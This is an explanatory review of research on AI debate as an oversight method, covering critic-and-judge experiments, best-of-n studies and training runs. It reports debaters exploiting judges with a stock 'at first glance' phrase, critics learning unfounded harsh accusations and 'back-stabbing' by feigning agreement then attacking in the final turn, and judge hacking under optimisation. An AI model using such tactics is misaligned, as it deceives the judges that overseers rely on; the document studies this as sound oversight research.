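A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does alignment research inside the company that built it. They assume that the system isn't extremely superhuman and that a few mistakes would be tolerable. Training continues during use so that developers can correct errors as they appear.

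The argument needs a debate protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't win. It uses prover-estimator debate, so it has to assume that the research questions meet that protocol's stability condition. A guarantee that the system is right on all but a small share of questions is enough when some mistakes are tolerable, but not when one wrong answer could be disastrous.

The safety case requires human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the system will face. It also requires some assurance that the debaters explore their options during training. If a model never tries a certain kind of honest argument, whether by accident or on purpose, it is never rewarded for it, and training may settle far from the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

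## One critique, or a critique and a rebuttal

Debates that split a claim into parts take many turns. In 2026, two research groups studied much shorter debates, in which a proposer solves a problem and a critic assesses the solution. One group removed the rebuttals and saw no measurable change in the judge's verdicts. The other found that a rebuttal helped on two kinds of task and hurt on a third.

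### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

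The proposer writes a solution. The critic, a copy of the same model, works through some tests and says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and neither may change position. A weaker judge, who sees the problem and everything the debaters have written, decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater is assigned a side, so they can both be right or both be wrong.

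In the matching consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution, which is a harder baseline to beat than a consultant with an assigned side.

### Macro-F1

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. For each label, "correct" or "wrong",

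F1 = 2c / (g + t),

where g is the number of solutions the judge gave that label, t is the number that deserved it, and c is the number in both groups. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

The table scales the results for one pair of models to 1,000 programs, of which 737 are correct and 263 wrong. The first row describes an imaginary judge.

| | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Accuracy | F1, "correct" | F1, "wrong" | Macro-F1 |
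|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 737 | 0 | 73.7% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Consultancy | 702 | 103 | 80.5% | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Debate | 703 | 176 | 87.9% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

In consultancy, the judge rejected 138 programs, 103 of them rightly, so F1 for "wrong" is 206 / (138 + 263), or 0.51.

A gain of about 14 points in macro-F1 is therefore only 7 or 8 points of accuracy. Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study with student debaters, raised a related worry in a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the researchers' post about their work. He pointed out that F1 can favour a judge who uses the two labels more evenly, even if that judge is guessing. The researchers replied that guessing each label as often as judges chose it in debate and consultancy would produce a difference of only about one point. Accuracy also rose wherever they had claimed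 a gain.

Michael also objected that a critic who may agree is not an adversary, which makes the protocol more like an elaborate grader than a debate. The objection holds, because the experiment tests whether a second opinion helps a weak judge and provides little evidence about a critic who is trying to win.

### Gains for three pairs of models out of five

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
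|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

For the three successful pairs, debate mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong solutions. These mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while the share of verdicts rejecting a correct solution hardly changed. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training, because it rewards the proposer for being wrong.

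The first gain in the table depends partly on instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. Simpler instructions improved consultancy and left debate about the same, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. A stronger judge also reduced the gain, which was 3.3 points when the 122B model judged debates between its own copies.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

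Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. Debaters must be better at checking solutions than at producing them, and the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. All the debaters met the first condition, so it isn't enough on its own. The critic was slightly worse than that judge for the gpt-oss models and 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen pair.

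The judge also has to check whether the critique is correct. The researchers had a Claude Opus model review correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. In full debates, the judges in the three successful pairs had done so in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates, and the smallest judge in 67% of the consultancies and 53% of the debates. With a critic present, these two judges more often summarised what the debaters had written.

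One gpt-oss debate was about a program that should output 1 when its input is 0 but outputs 4. In its last speech, the critic pointed to this input, which was enough to show that the program was wrong, but misstated the program's output. The judge never ran the program on that input. It described a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

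The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. There were only five pairs, and both conditions either held or failed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters. No person checked the reviewing model's labels. The researchers' post also reports that the 35B Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Still, the researchers suspect that judges mostly defer to the critic, and a judge can apparently reach the critic's conclusion even after tracing a program line by line.

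### Removing the rebuttals

To measure what the later speeches add, Elasky and colleagues also ran a short version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. In June they added three sets of competition mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight combinations of models and tasks.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | With critique | With critique and rebuttals |
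|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen 35B / 4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen 35B / 4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

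Where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique. Rebuttals added at most two points anywhere, and the smallest judge did five points worse with them on mathematics. They also raised the cost of the larger Qwen pair's coding debates from about $21 to $58.

For gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with the bare solution as with debate. The researchers count this result as a success because debate beat consultancy, 0.746 to 0.682, but consultancy scored lower because the consultant's defence misled the judge.

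The finding that rebuttals made no measurable difference is stronger for code than for logic. Judging by the number of verdicts that changed, the margin of error is roughly between 1 and 2.5 points of accuracy for each pair on code, but more than 4 points for Opus on logic, where there were only 119 puzzles. A large benefit on code is therefore unlikely, while a modest one on logic is still possible. The study's power calculation covers a different comparison, between debate and consultancy for the two unsuccessful pairs, where the study could have missed a gain smaller than 3 to 5 points.

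Rebuttals changed 132 of the smallest judge's 988 verdicts on code, 104 of them from rejecting a solution to accepting it. About half of the 132 changes corrected a mistake, and the other half introduced one.

Rebuttals could also add little under this protocol. The critic's opening assessment included the tests it had worked through, and both the judge and the proposer could read it, so reasoning that other protocols hide was public from the start. In the May experiments, the critic agreed with 68% to 82% of solutions, depending on the models. When it agreed, both debaters used their later speeches to defend the same view.

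The rule against changing position could also stop a critic from using what it found later. In one debate, the program had to build a tree with certain properties or answer "No" if none existed. The critic declared the program correct. While preparing its first speech, it realised that the program would wrongly answer "Yes" for one small input, but it recalled its instruction to keep its position and again called the program correct. The judge still rejected the program because of this flaw, and Elasky and colleagues present the debate as a success for the critic. In its next speech, the proposer played down the same input, which suggests that the critic's private reasoning had leaked into the transcript.

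In an earlier study, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako used weaker models and found that judges did as well or better without speeches. The one hint that optimisation might change this came from logic puzzles, where choosing the best of four drafts for each speech raised the judge's accuracy by up to 7.5 points in debates but barely changed it in consultancy.

### Fifty solutions, fifty critiques of each

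The research organisation Arcadia Alignment tested optimisation more directly in 2026. It measured proposer accuracy to find out what a proposer would learn if it trained on the judge's scores.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts per question and cost about $500. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, said in one word whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

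The main experiments used 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, puzzles from the older ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts.

The researchers imitated training with best-of-n sampling, drawing n solutions from each question's pool and allowing repeats. If the pool holds N solutions, ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the chance of ending up with the solution of rank r is

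(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that every draw ranks r or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions and one draw, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top solution's chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The top five together have a 65% chance, and the whole bottom half has 0.1%. The researchers could therefore vary the pressure on the proposer without generating new solutions.

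The critic chooses by the same formula with the ranking reversed, since its goal is a low score from the judge. The proposer then selects among solutions by the average score each would receive against such a critic. Rebuttals add another layer in the same way.

### What a critique and a rebuttal changed

Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval led to judge hacking, with the proposer's programs winning more often but being correct less often. But on the puzzles, the same selection raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 points.

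Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on both code and Lean proofs. The proposer won less often, and more of its selected solutions were correct. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and puzzles. On Lean, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so the rebuttals were helping wrong proofs pass. These patterns were broadly the same with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen more or less at random.

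Optimising the critic, by selecting the critiques that hurt the proposer most, made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment treats this as inconclusive, because stricter selection leaves fewer critiques and noisier estimates. The proposer may also have faced too little pressure for a stronger critic to be necessary.

A follow-up analysis posted with the study offers another explanation. Even without optimisation, a solution's score was an average over many critiques. This averaging helped a lot, and choosing the strongest critiques added little except on code with rebuttals. In these results, "adding a critique" therefore means averaging the judge's reactions to up to fifty critiques. A score based on only one critique per solution should be noisier.

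A stronger critique can also win with a bad argument. In one programming problem, a walker starts at the hub of a network with several arms, moves at random, and paints each point on arrival. The program has to calculate the average number of steps until everything is painted, and the proposer's formula was wrong. For two arms with one point each, it gives 6. The most damaging critique gave 4 as the true figure, and the judge's score for the solution fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true figure is 5. The first step paints one point. Each later attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The formula does fail, but the judge didn't notice that the critic's answer was also wrong.

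### Critics with no private place to think

To save money, Arcadia Alignment switched off Sonnet's hidden reasoning. Critics then had to start listing flaws before working out whether there were any. Often a critic would announce a flaw, realize mid-speech that it wasn't one, and go through several more supposed flaws before reaching a real error. After reading so many false accusations, the judge was suspicious of that one too.

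For example, in a weaker critique of the walker program, the critic called the formula "almost certainly wrong" and showed the judge four small test cases. It reported that the formula gave the right answer in all four, in one case because the critic had made an arithmetic mistake. It ended by insisting that some larger case would fail. The judge gave the program, which was wrong, a 59% chance of being correct.

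A critic with a private scratchpad could have dropped the failed attempts and presented only the case that worked, giving the judge a shorter and more credible speech. Hidden reasoning would have helped the honest side in this example, but a dishonest critic could use the same privacy to pick the false accusation that sounds best. The instructions probably also made matters worse, because they forbade critics to concede or hedge even when the solution was correct. A critic who found nothing wrong therefore had to invent something.

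Arcadia Alignment reports this problem as a limitation and did not repeat the experiment with reasoning switched on, so the size of the effect is unknown. Reasoning doesn't eliminate false accusations. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics could think before taking a position, yet on code they rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of all debates. In one case, the critic left out a step when tracing the program. The proposer pointed this out, and the critic repeated the same trace.

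### More thinking or more debate

To check whether debate helped only by adding text, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet write new solutions with reasoning switched on and no debate. Sonnet could use up to as many thinking tokens (words or pieces of words in its hidden reasoning) as the longest critique and rebuttal contained together.

Extra thinking raised proposer accuracy on all three tasks. It did better than debate on Lean proofs but worse on code and puzzles.

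Thinking produces better solutions, while in this experiment debate only helped the judge choose among existing ones, so it couldn't help if all fifty proofs were wrong. Lean proofs seem to need a long unbroken chain of reasoning, which a critic can't supply afterwards. But the judge is still easy to fool when the proposer thinks longer, and on two of the three tasks the accuracy of that proposer still fell under strong selection.

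The thinking budget matched the length of one debate, but the debate scores drew on thousands of critiques and rebuttals per question, so debate used far more computation in total. The result still shows that transcript length alone doesn't explain debate's advantage on code and puzzles. The researchers didn't report a test that gave the proposer both extra thinking and a critic, though a developer would probably use the two together.

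### How both results on rebuttals can be true

Elasky and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts on one solution per problem, while Arcadia Alignment ranked many solutions to the same problem. Suppose that after a critique the judge gives a correct solution a score of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.7, and that a rebuttal then raises the correct solution to 0.8 and leaves the wrong one unchanged. The judge accepts both solutions before and after the rebuttal, so macro-F1 doesn't change. But a proposer that selects the highest-scoring solution now picks the correct one. A rebuttal can therefore improve the training signal without improving the verdicts. On Lean, it could also make the ranking worse without changing the verdicts.

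The critics also differed. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics could think before speaking and could agree with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's critics could do neither, so they regularly invented flaws in correct solutions, which gave the proposer something to rebut. Some of the benefit of rebuttals on code and puzzles may come from countering false criticisms that a more thoughtful critic would not have made. Arcadia Alignment's debates also favoured the proposer by giving it the last word, whereas the proposer and critic spoke simultaneously in the others.

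Differences between the judges seem a less likely explanation, at least on code. Arcadia Alignment's judge normally answered in a single word, while the other judges reasoned before their verdicts. But letting Arcadia Alignment's judge reason about the programming problems hardly changed the results with a critic or a rebuttal.

How much of this carries over to training depends on how closely best-of-n approximates it. The researchers rely on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports that the score a model optimises and the true quality of its answers are related in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But that work didn't involve an opponent, and best-of-n treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a proposer learns on one question and uses on all the others. Elasky and colleagues also limit their conclusion to verdicts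 without training. When Kenton and colleagues did train a proposer and a critic, adding a rebuttal made up for a weaker judge.

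## Research groups' first attempts to train debaters

Training can teach a debater new skills and tricks, whereas best-of-N sampling can only choose among speeches the model would already write. In the earliest training experiments, researchers assigned each debater a side. In July 2026, experimenters reported training runs in which the proposer chose its own answer. The proposer got more problems right, but the judge increasingly rejected its correct solutions.

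### Anthropic's single speeches

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Radhakrishnan describes training Claude 2, then Anthropic's main model, to debate questions about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and become incoherent over several rounds. In the new format, two copies of the model each gave one speech defending an assigned answer. Neither saw the other's speech, so each could only answer objections it expected. The debaters had no scratchpad, and the judge read everything they wrote. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

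One published debate is about where a character called Dan takes his companion, Blote. The correct answer is a prison. The honest debater quoted a passage in which their machine goes through a barred door, but the quotation failed the strict automatic check, so the judge saw it marked as unverified. The dishonest debater used only verified quotations and said that nothing in the story pointed to a prison. With a second speech, the honest debater could have corrected its quotation.

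Radhakrishnan trained the debaters by reinforcement learning. The reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities. This difference equals

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability the judge gives to the debater's answer. If p is 80%, the debater earns 1.39 and its opponent loses 1.39. If p is 99%, the figure is 4.60, so a debater still gains a lot by making a convinced judge more certain.

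In early runs with a fixed judge, the debaters learned to defend wrong answers by saying that the correct answer might seem right "at first glance" but that a closer look favoured the other one. The judge tended to favour answers defended with this stock phrase, even though it had nothing to do with the story. Radhakrishnan then began training the judge on the correct answers alongside the debaters, and the problem went away.

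Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the speeches, stayed at about 67%. The speeches therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points before training and 11 points after. But the improvement seems to have come from training the judge rather than the debaters. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strengths using the same judge, stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. When one debater was stronger than the other, it had a large advantage whether or not it was right, though the trained judge resisted this somewhat better.

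This remedy requires questions with known answers. Anthropic's longer-term plan was to train the judge on such questions, then freeze it and train debaters on a new subject. The 2023 experiment covered only one kind of task, so it couldn't test whether a judge's resistance to tricks would carry over to other tasks.

### Two speeches and a frozen judge

For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of question. Each debater gave two speeches. The debaters gave their opening speeches simultaneously, then read both openings and gave their second speeches simultaneously. The researchers adapted their instructions from those of Khan and colleagues but left out the private scratchpad, so the debaters wrote their speeches directly.

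The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before any consultancy training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on the verdicts of human judges from earlier experiments, then kept it fixed.

The debaters first learned to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. They then trained by self-play with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better text in each pair more likely, without changing the model's behavior too much.

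Standard DPO uses only which text was better, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge ends up giving the debater's answer probability r₀ after one speech and r₁ after another, the model learns to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

A lead of 10 percentage points makes this 67%, and a lead of 50 points makes it 97%. The researchers also tried basing the preference on log-odds, the quantity Anthropic had used as its reward. The resulting model won 42% of its debates against the one trained on plain probabilities.

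To get pairs of speeches, the researchers had one debater write two different openings. The debate then continued separately from each opening, and the same debater wrote two versions of its second speech in each branch, producing four complete debates. An opening's score was the judge's average confidence over the two debates that contained it, so the score took into account the opponent's reply to that opening.

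After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated earlier debates. When it debated copies of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the earlier version (p < 10⁻⁶). Accuracy improved on both easier and harder questions. The researchers hadn't rewarded the debaters for the judge's accuracy. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

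### Most of the gain didn't need a reply

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over models saved at different points in training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, assigned the correct answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
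| Double consultancy | The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who have read each other's openings | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate came from hearing both sides and comparing them directly, without any rebuttals. The other two points can't be attributed entirely to rebuttals, because the debaters and consultants had also trained differently.

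The researchers separated these effects by training another set of models to give only one speech each. Judges were as accurate with one-speech debates as with two-speech ones. In the one-speech format, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, and they produced equal accuracy at the start of training. From about halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with the models trained for debate, though the difference from the final consultancy model wasn't statistically significant.

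An opponent can therefore be useful in training even if neither side replies to the other. A debater that makes a claim without evidence loses to an opponent with a good quotation, so it learns to quote, whereas a consultant has no opponent to offer better evidence. This gives designers with limited resources a reason to add an opponent before they add more rounds.

### More quotations and poor rebuttals

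The trained debaters quoted 96% more words than the model that had only imitated debates. Trained consultants quoted about 70% less than before, although this change was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first speeches.

The debaters also seem to have learned arguments that work on more than one judge. Their win rates under the original judge and under an ordinary version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the quirks of the judge they trained with.

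Quoting more doesn't always give a debater better evidence. In one published debate, two copies of the fully trained model argue over whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The debater arguing for marriage ends with a long quotation about the man kicking a broken lift, which has little to do with the question.

The other debater's rebuttals are worse. In its opening speech, it accuses its opponent of quoting words that aren't in the story, before the opponent has said anything. In its second speech, it claims the opponent misquoted a line about needing a wife for "at least a year or two", but the line it gives as the correct one is identical. It makes this accusation in the final round, so the opponent can't answer it.

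Arnesen and colleagues suggest that second speeches didn't help either because the debaters weren't really refuting each other or because the judge didn't benefit from the refutations. This debate is an example of the first problem. The result therefore provides little evidence about how useful a second speech would be from a model that can read its opponent's argument properly.

### A proposer that chooses its own answer

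The July 2026 experimenters wanted to know whether debate would improve the answers themselves, so they did not assign sides. They first considered having both debaters propose solutions, but the two often gave essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about minor details. The experimenters therefore made one model the proposer and the other the critic.

They used the harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The longer of their two debate protocols had four turns and six steps of writing:

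1. The proposer reasons in private.
2. The proposer presents a solution.
3. The critic reads the solution and reasons in private.
4. The critic gives its critique.
5. The proposer writes a rebuttal.
6. The critic gives a final response.

Each step could have at most 768 tokens, very roughly 500 to 600 English words. The cap also applied to private reasoning, so the proposer had little room to work through a hard problem. Neither side got another private step after its first speech. In the shorter protocol, the debate ended after the critique.

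The experimenters compared both protocols with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution, and with rewards from checked answers (RLVR). They expected RLVR to give the best results and consultancy the worst. They used two judges, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Qwen3-30B, the debaters' model.

| | Weak judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | Strong judge (Qwen3-30B) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer accuracy | Rose in every run. Checked answers did best, consultancy worst, and both debates came in between | Rose in every run, with no clear separation between protocols |
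| Correct solutions rejected in the four-turn debate | Increased sharply after about 50 training steps | Increased more slowly and less |

The strong judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. With the weak judge, both debate protocols beat consultancy. The experimenters did not claim that either debate length was better, and a small difference would mean little with one run per condition. The runs therefore support having a critic but don't show that the proposer learns more when it can reply.

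### How the proposer improved while the judge got worse

In the four-turn debates with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising.

This is possible because the experimenters ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the proposers' average reward from each proposer's reward. Training therefore made a solution more likely if it did better than the other attempts at the same problem, even if the proposer usually lost.

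Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct and four are wrong. A generous judge accepts the correct ones 90% of the time and the wrong ones 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is 0.8, and correct solutions average 0.1 more than this and wrong ones 0.1 less. If the critic then makes the judge so suspicious that it accepts correct solutions only 20% of the time and wrong ones never, the average reward drops to 0.1. Correct solutions still average 0.1 more than this and wrong ones 0.1 less, so the proposer has as much incentive as before to give correct solutions.

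This stops working when the judge rejects all eight solutions, because they all get the same reward and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. In the example, this happens in about two thirds of cases if the judge accepts correct solutions only 10% of the time. A critic that wins almost every debate can therefore stop the proposer from learning, even if the few solutions the judge accepts are all correct.

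The experimenters suggest that a developer who only wants better solutions might accept falling judge accuracy. But one model plays both roles, so as it learns to solve problems as a proposer, it also learns to make false accusations as a critic. A useful follow-up would test whether it also makes false accusations outside debates.

### Two ways the critic learned to win

When the experimenters read the debates, they found that the critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it contained a mistake. The critic might call a solution incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof" without identifying an error. The weak judge seemed unable to resist this strong language.

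The experimenters call the other habit "back-stabbing". In the four-turn debates, the critic learned to say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, and then to declare it wrong in its final speech, after the proposer's rebuttal. The extra round was supposed to let the proposer defend itself, but the proposer had nothing to rebut when its turn came and no turns left after the critic attacked.

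The experimenters attribute both habits mainly to two features of the protocol: the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge turned against the solution, and there was no separate reward for honesty. The critic was therefore rewarded as much for persuading the judge to reject a correct solution as for exposing a real mistake. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, but this didn't prevent either habit.

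This incentive becomes a bigger problem as the proposer improves. If nine out of ten solutions are correct and the judge is accurate, a critic that attacks only real mistakes can win at most one debate in ten. To win more often, it has to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

The critic also had the last word in both protocols. The proposer could not answer the critique at all in the two-turn version, and in the four-turn version it could answer the first critique but not the final one. Moving second mattered less in the image game when the players were stronger, but players in that game could only reveal real pixels. A critic writing in words can invent an objection in the last turn, so stronger players may not make the last word less valuable.

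A harsh critique can work even when the critic doesn't have the last word, because a judge who responds mainly to confident language may remember the accusation and overlook the proposer's reply. Changing the order of turns would therefore probably do more to prevent back-stabbing than harsh critiques in general.

### Possible repairs

The experimenters suggest ending with simultaneous final statements. The critic could then no longer read the proposer's last speech before writing its own, but it could still save its attack for the final statement, where the proposer still couldn't answer it. A designer could also forbid new objections in the final statements, but someone would have to enforce the rule, and a judge who falls for emphatic language may not notice that an objection is new.

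Giving the proposer the last word would stop the critic from saving arguments until nobody can reply, but the proposer could then do the same. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, the proposer spoke last, and its rebuttals helped wrong solutions win on Lean proofs. It's not obvious which side should have the advantage of speaking last, because a false final critique can lead the judge to reject a correct solution and a false final rebuttal can lead it to reward a wrong one.

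The experimenters also suggest **a large penalty for unfounded critiques**, applied to the critic if the proposer can show that its objection was baseless. This would change the reward itself and make false accusations risky. But if the same weak judge decides which objections are baseless, the proposer has a reason to call every critique baseless, and honest critics may stay silent about subtle mistakes they can't easily prove. Checking the objection separately, for example by running a program on the input where the critic says it fails, would be more reliable on tasks that allow it.

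The experimenters hadn't tested either repair, and they say that blocking one trick may lead to a subtler one. Kenton and colleagues reported in August 2026 that they had used a simpler restriction, word limits, to keep critics from dominating the judge.

Developers could also train the judge, which worked against Anthropic's stock phrase in 2023. The July 2026 experimenters also mention fine-tuning judges on a small set of debates with human verdicts. Such a judge could learn to treat a critic's sudden change of position as suspicious. But the critic would keep adapting, so developers would need new labelled debates throughout training.

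### How much weight the 2026 runs can bear

The experimenters ran each condition in the main results only once, with a single random seed. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the seed, so the protocols in the table might rank differently if the runs were repeated. The experimenters say that their other runs were consistent with these, but they call the results "signs-of-life" rather than a firm comparison. One run in the four-turn setup cost about $250, and repeating several conditions three times could cost $3,000.

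The comparison may also be biased towards debate. The experimenters acknowledge that they were partly aiming for a positive result and spent more effort on the instructions for debate than for consultancy. They also did no run with an untrained critic, so they could not tell whether the proposer benefited from an opponent that kept learning or from criticism of any kind. Arcadia Alignment later found little measurable benefit from optimising the critic, but it did not train any models.

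Kenton and colleagues argue that Qwen3-30B could already solve and judge most MATH questions, and they suspect that the experimenters restricted its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. If so, some of the rise in proposer accuracy may have come from the model learning to fit its solutions into 768 tokens rather than getting better at mathematics. This would help explain why accuracy rose in every run, including consultancy, but it wouldn't by itself explain why debate did better than consultancy with the weak judge, since both had the same token limit.

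The evidence that the critic learned bad habits is stronger than the evidence that debate has an advantage. The experimenters saw the same habits with both judges, though the habits appeared later with the better judge. They published debates from several stages of training. The habits also follow directly from what the critic was rewarded for, so a larger model with the same rewards could well learn them too.

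## Google DeepMind's training runs with hidden reasoning and word limits

*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) described training runs from July 2026 in which the proposer improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge. In August, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported runs in which the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. These runs used a more capable model, harder problems and a limit on how much the critic could write. Adding the critic raised the proposer's best accuracy by only about two percentage points, but it prevented the decline in accuracy that occurred without a critic.

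### One model in both roles

The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of them and tested on the other half. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The debaters' model started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

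The researchers compared three protocols:

- **No critic:** the judge reads only the proposer's solution.
- **One critique:** the critic reads the solution and responds, and the judge reads both.
- **Critique and rebuttal:** the proposer also answers the critique before the judge votes.

As an estimate of the best possible result, they also trained a proposer on checked answers (RLVR).

To train the model on a three-turn debate, a program picks one turn at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, then writes several versions of the chosen turn, and the debate continues from each version to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update. The model can therefore learn which of several rebuttals works best against the same critique, and which solutions do best after a critique and a rebuttal.

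### How hidden reasoning enters the reward

The model reasons privately before each speech, and the opponent and judge see only the speech. The proposer's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution it defends.

A program checks that the model has marked off its private reasoning in the required format, but nobody grades the content. If the format is wrong, −1 replaces the whole reward, so even a proposer that won six votes would get −1 instead of 0.75.

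Otherwise, the hidden reasoning affects the reward only through the speech that follows it. Training therefore encourages whatever reasoning leads to speeches that win votes, whether that is careful checking or planning a bluff.

### Measuring whether the judge is still reliable

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

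MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

The table shows three imaginary judges reading the same 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

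| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Too easily convinced | 69 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Too suspicious | 14 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 44% | 0.26 |

For the careful judge, the numerator is 63 × 21 − 9 × 7 = 1,260 and the denominator is about 2,058. The second judge is right 72% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% it would get by accepting everything, and its low MCC reflects this. MCC also drops when a critic makes the judge too suspicious, as happened in July.

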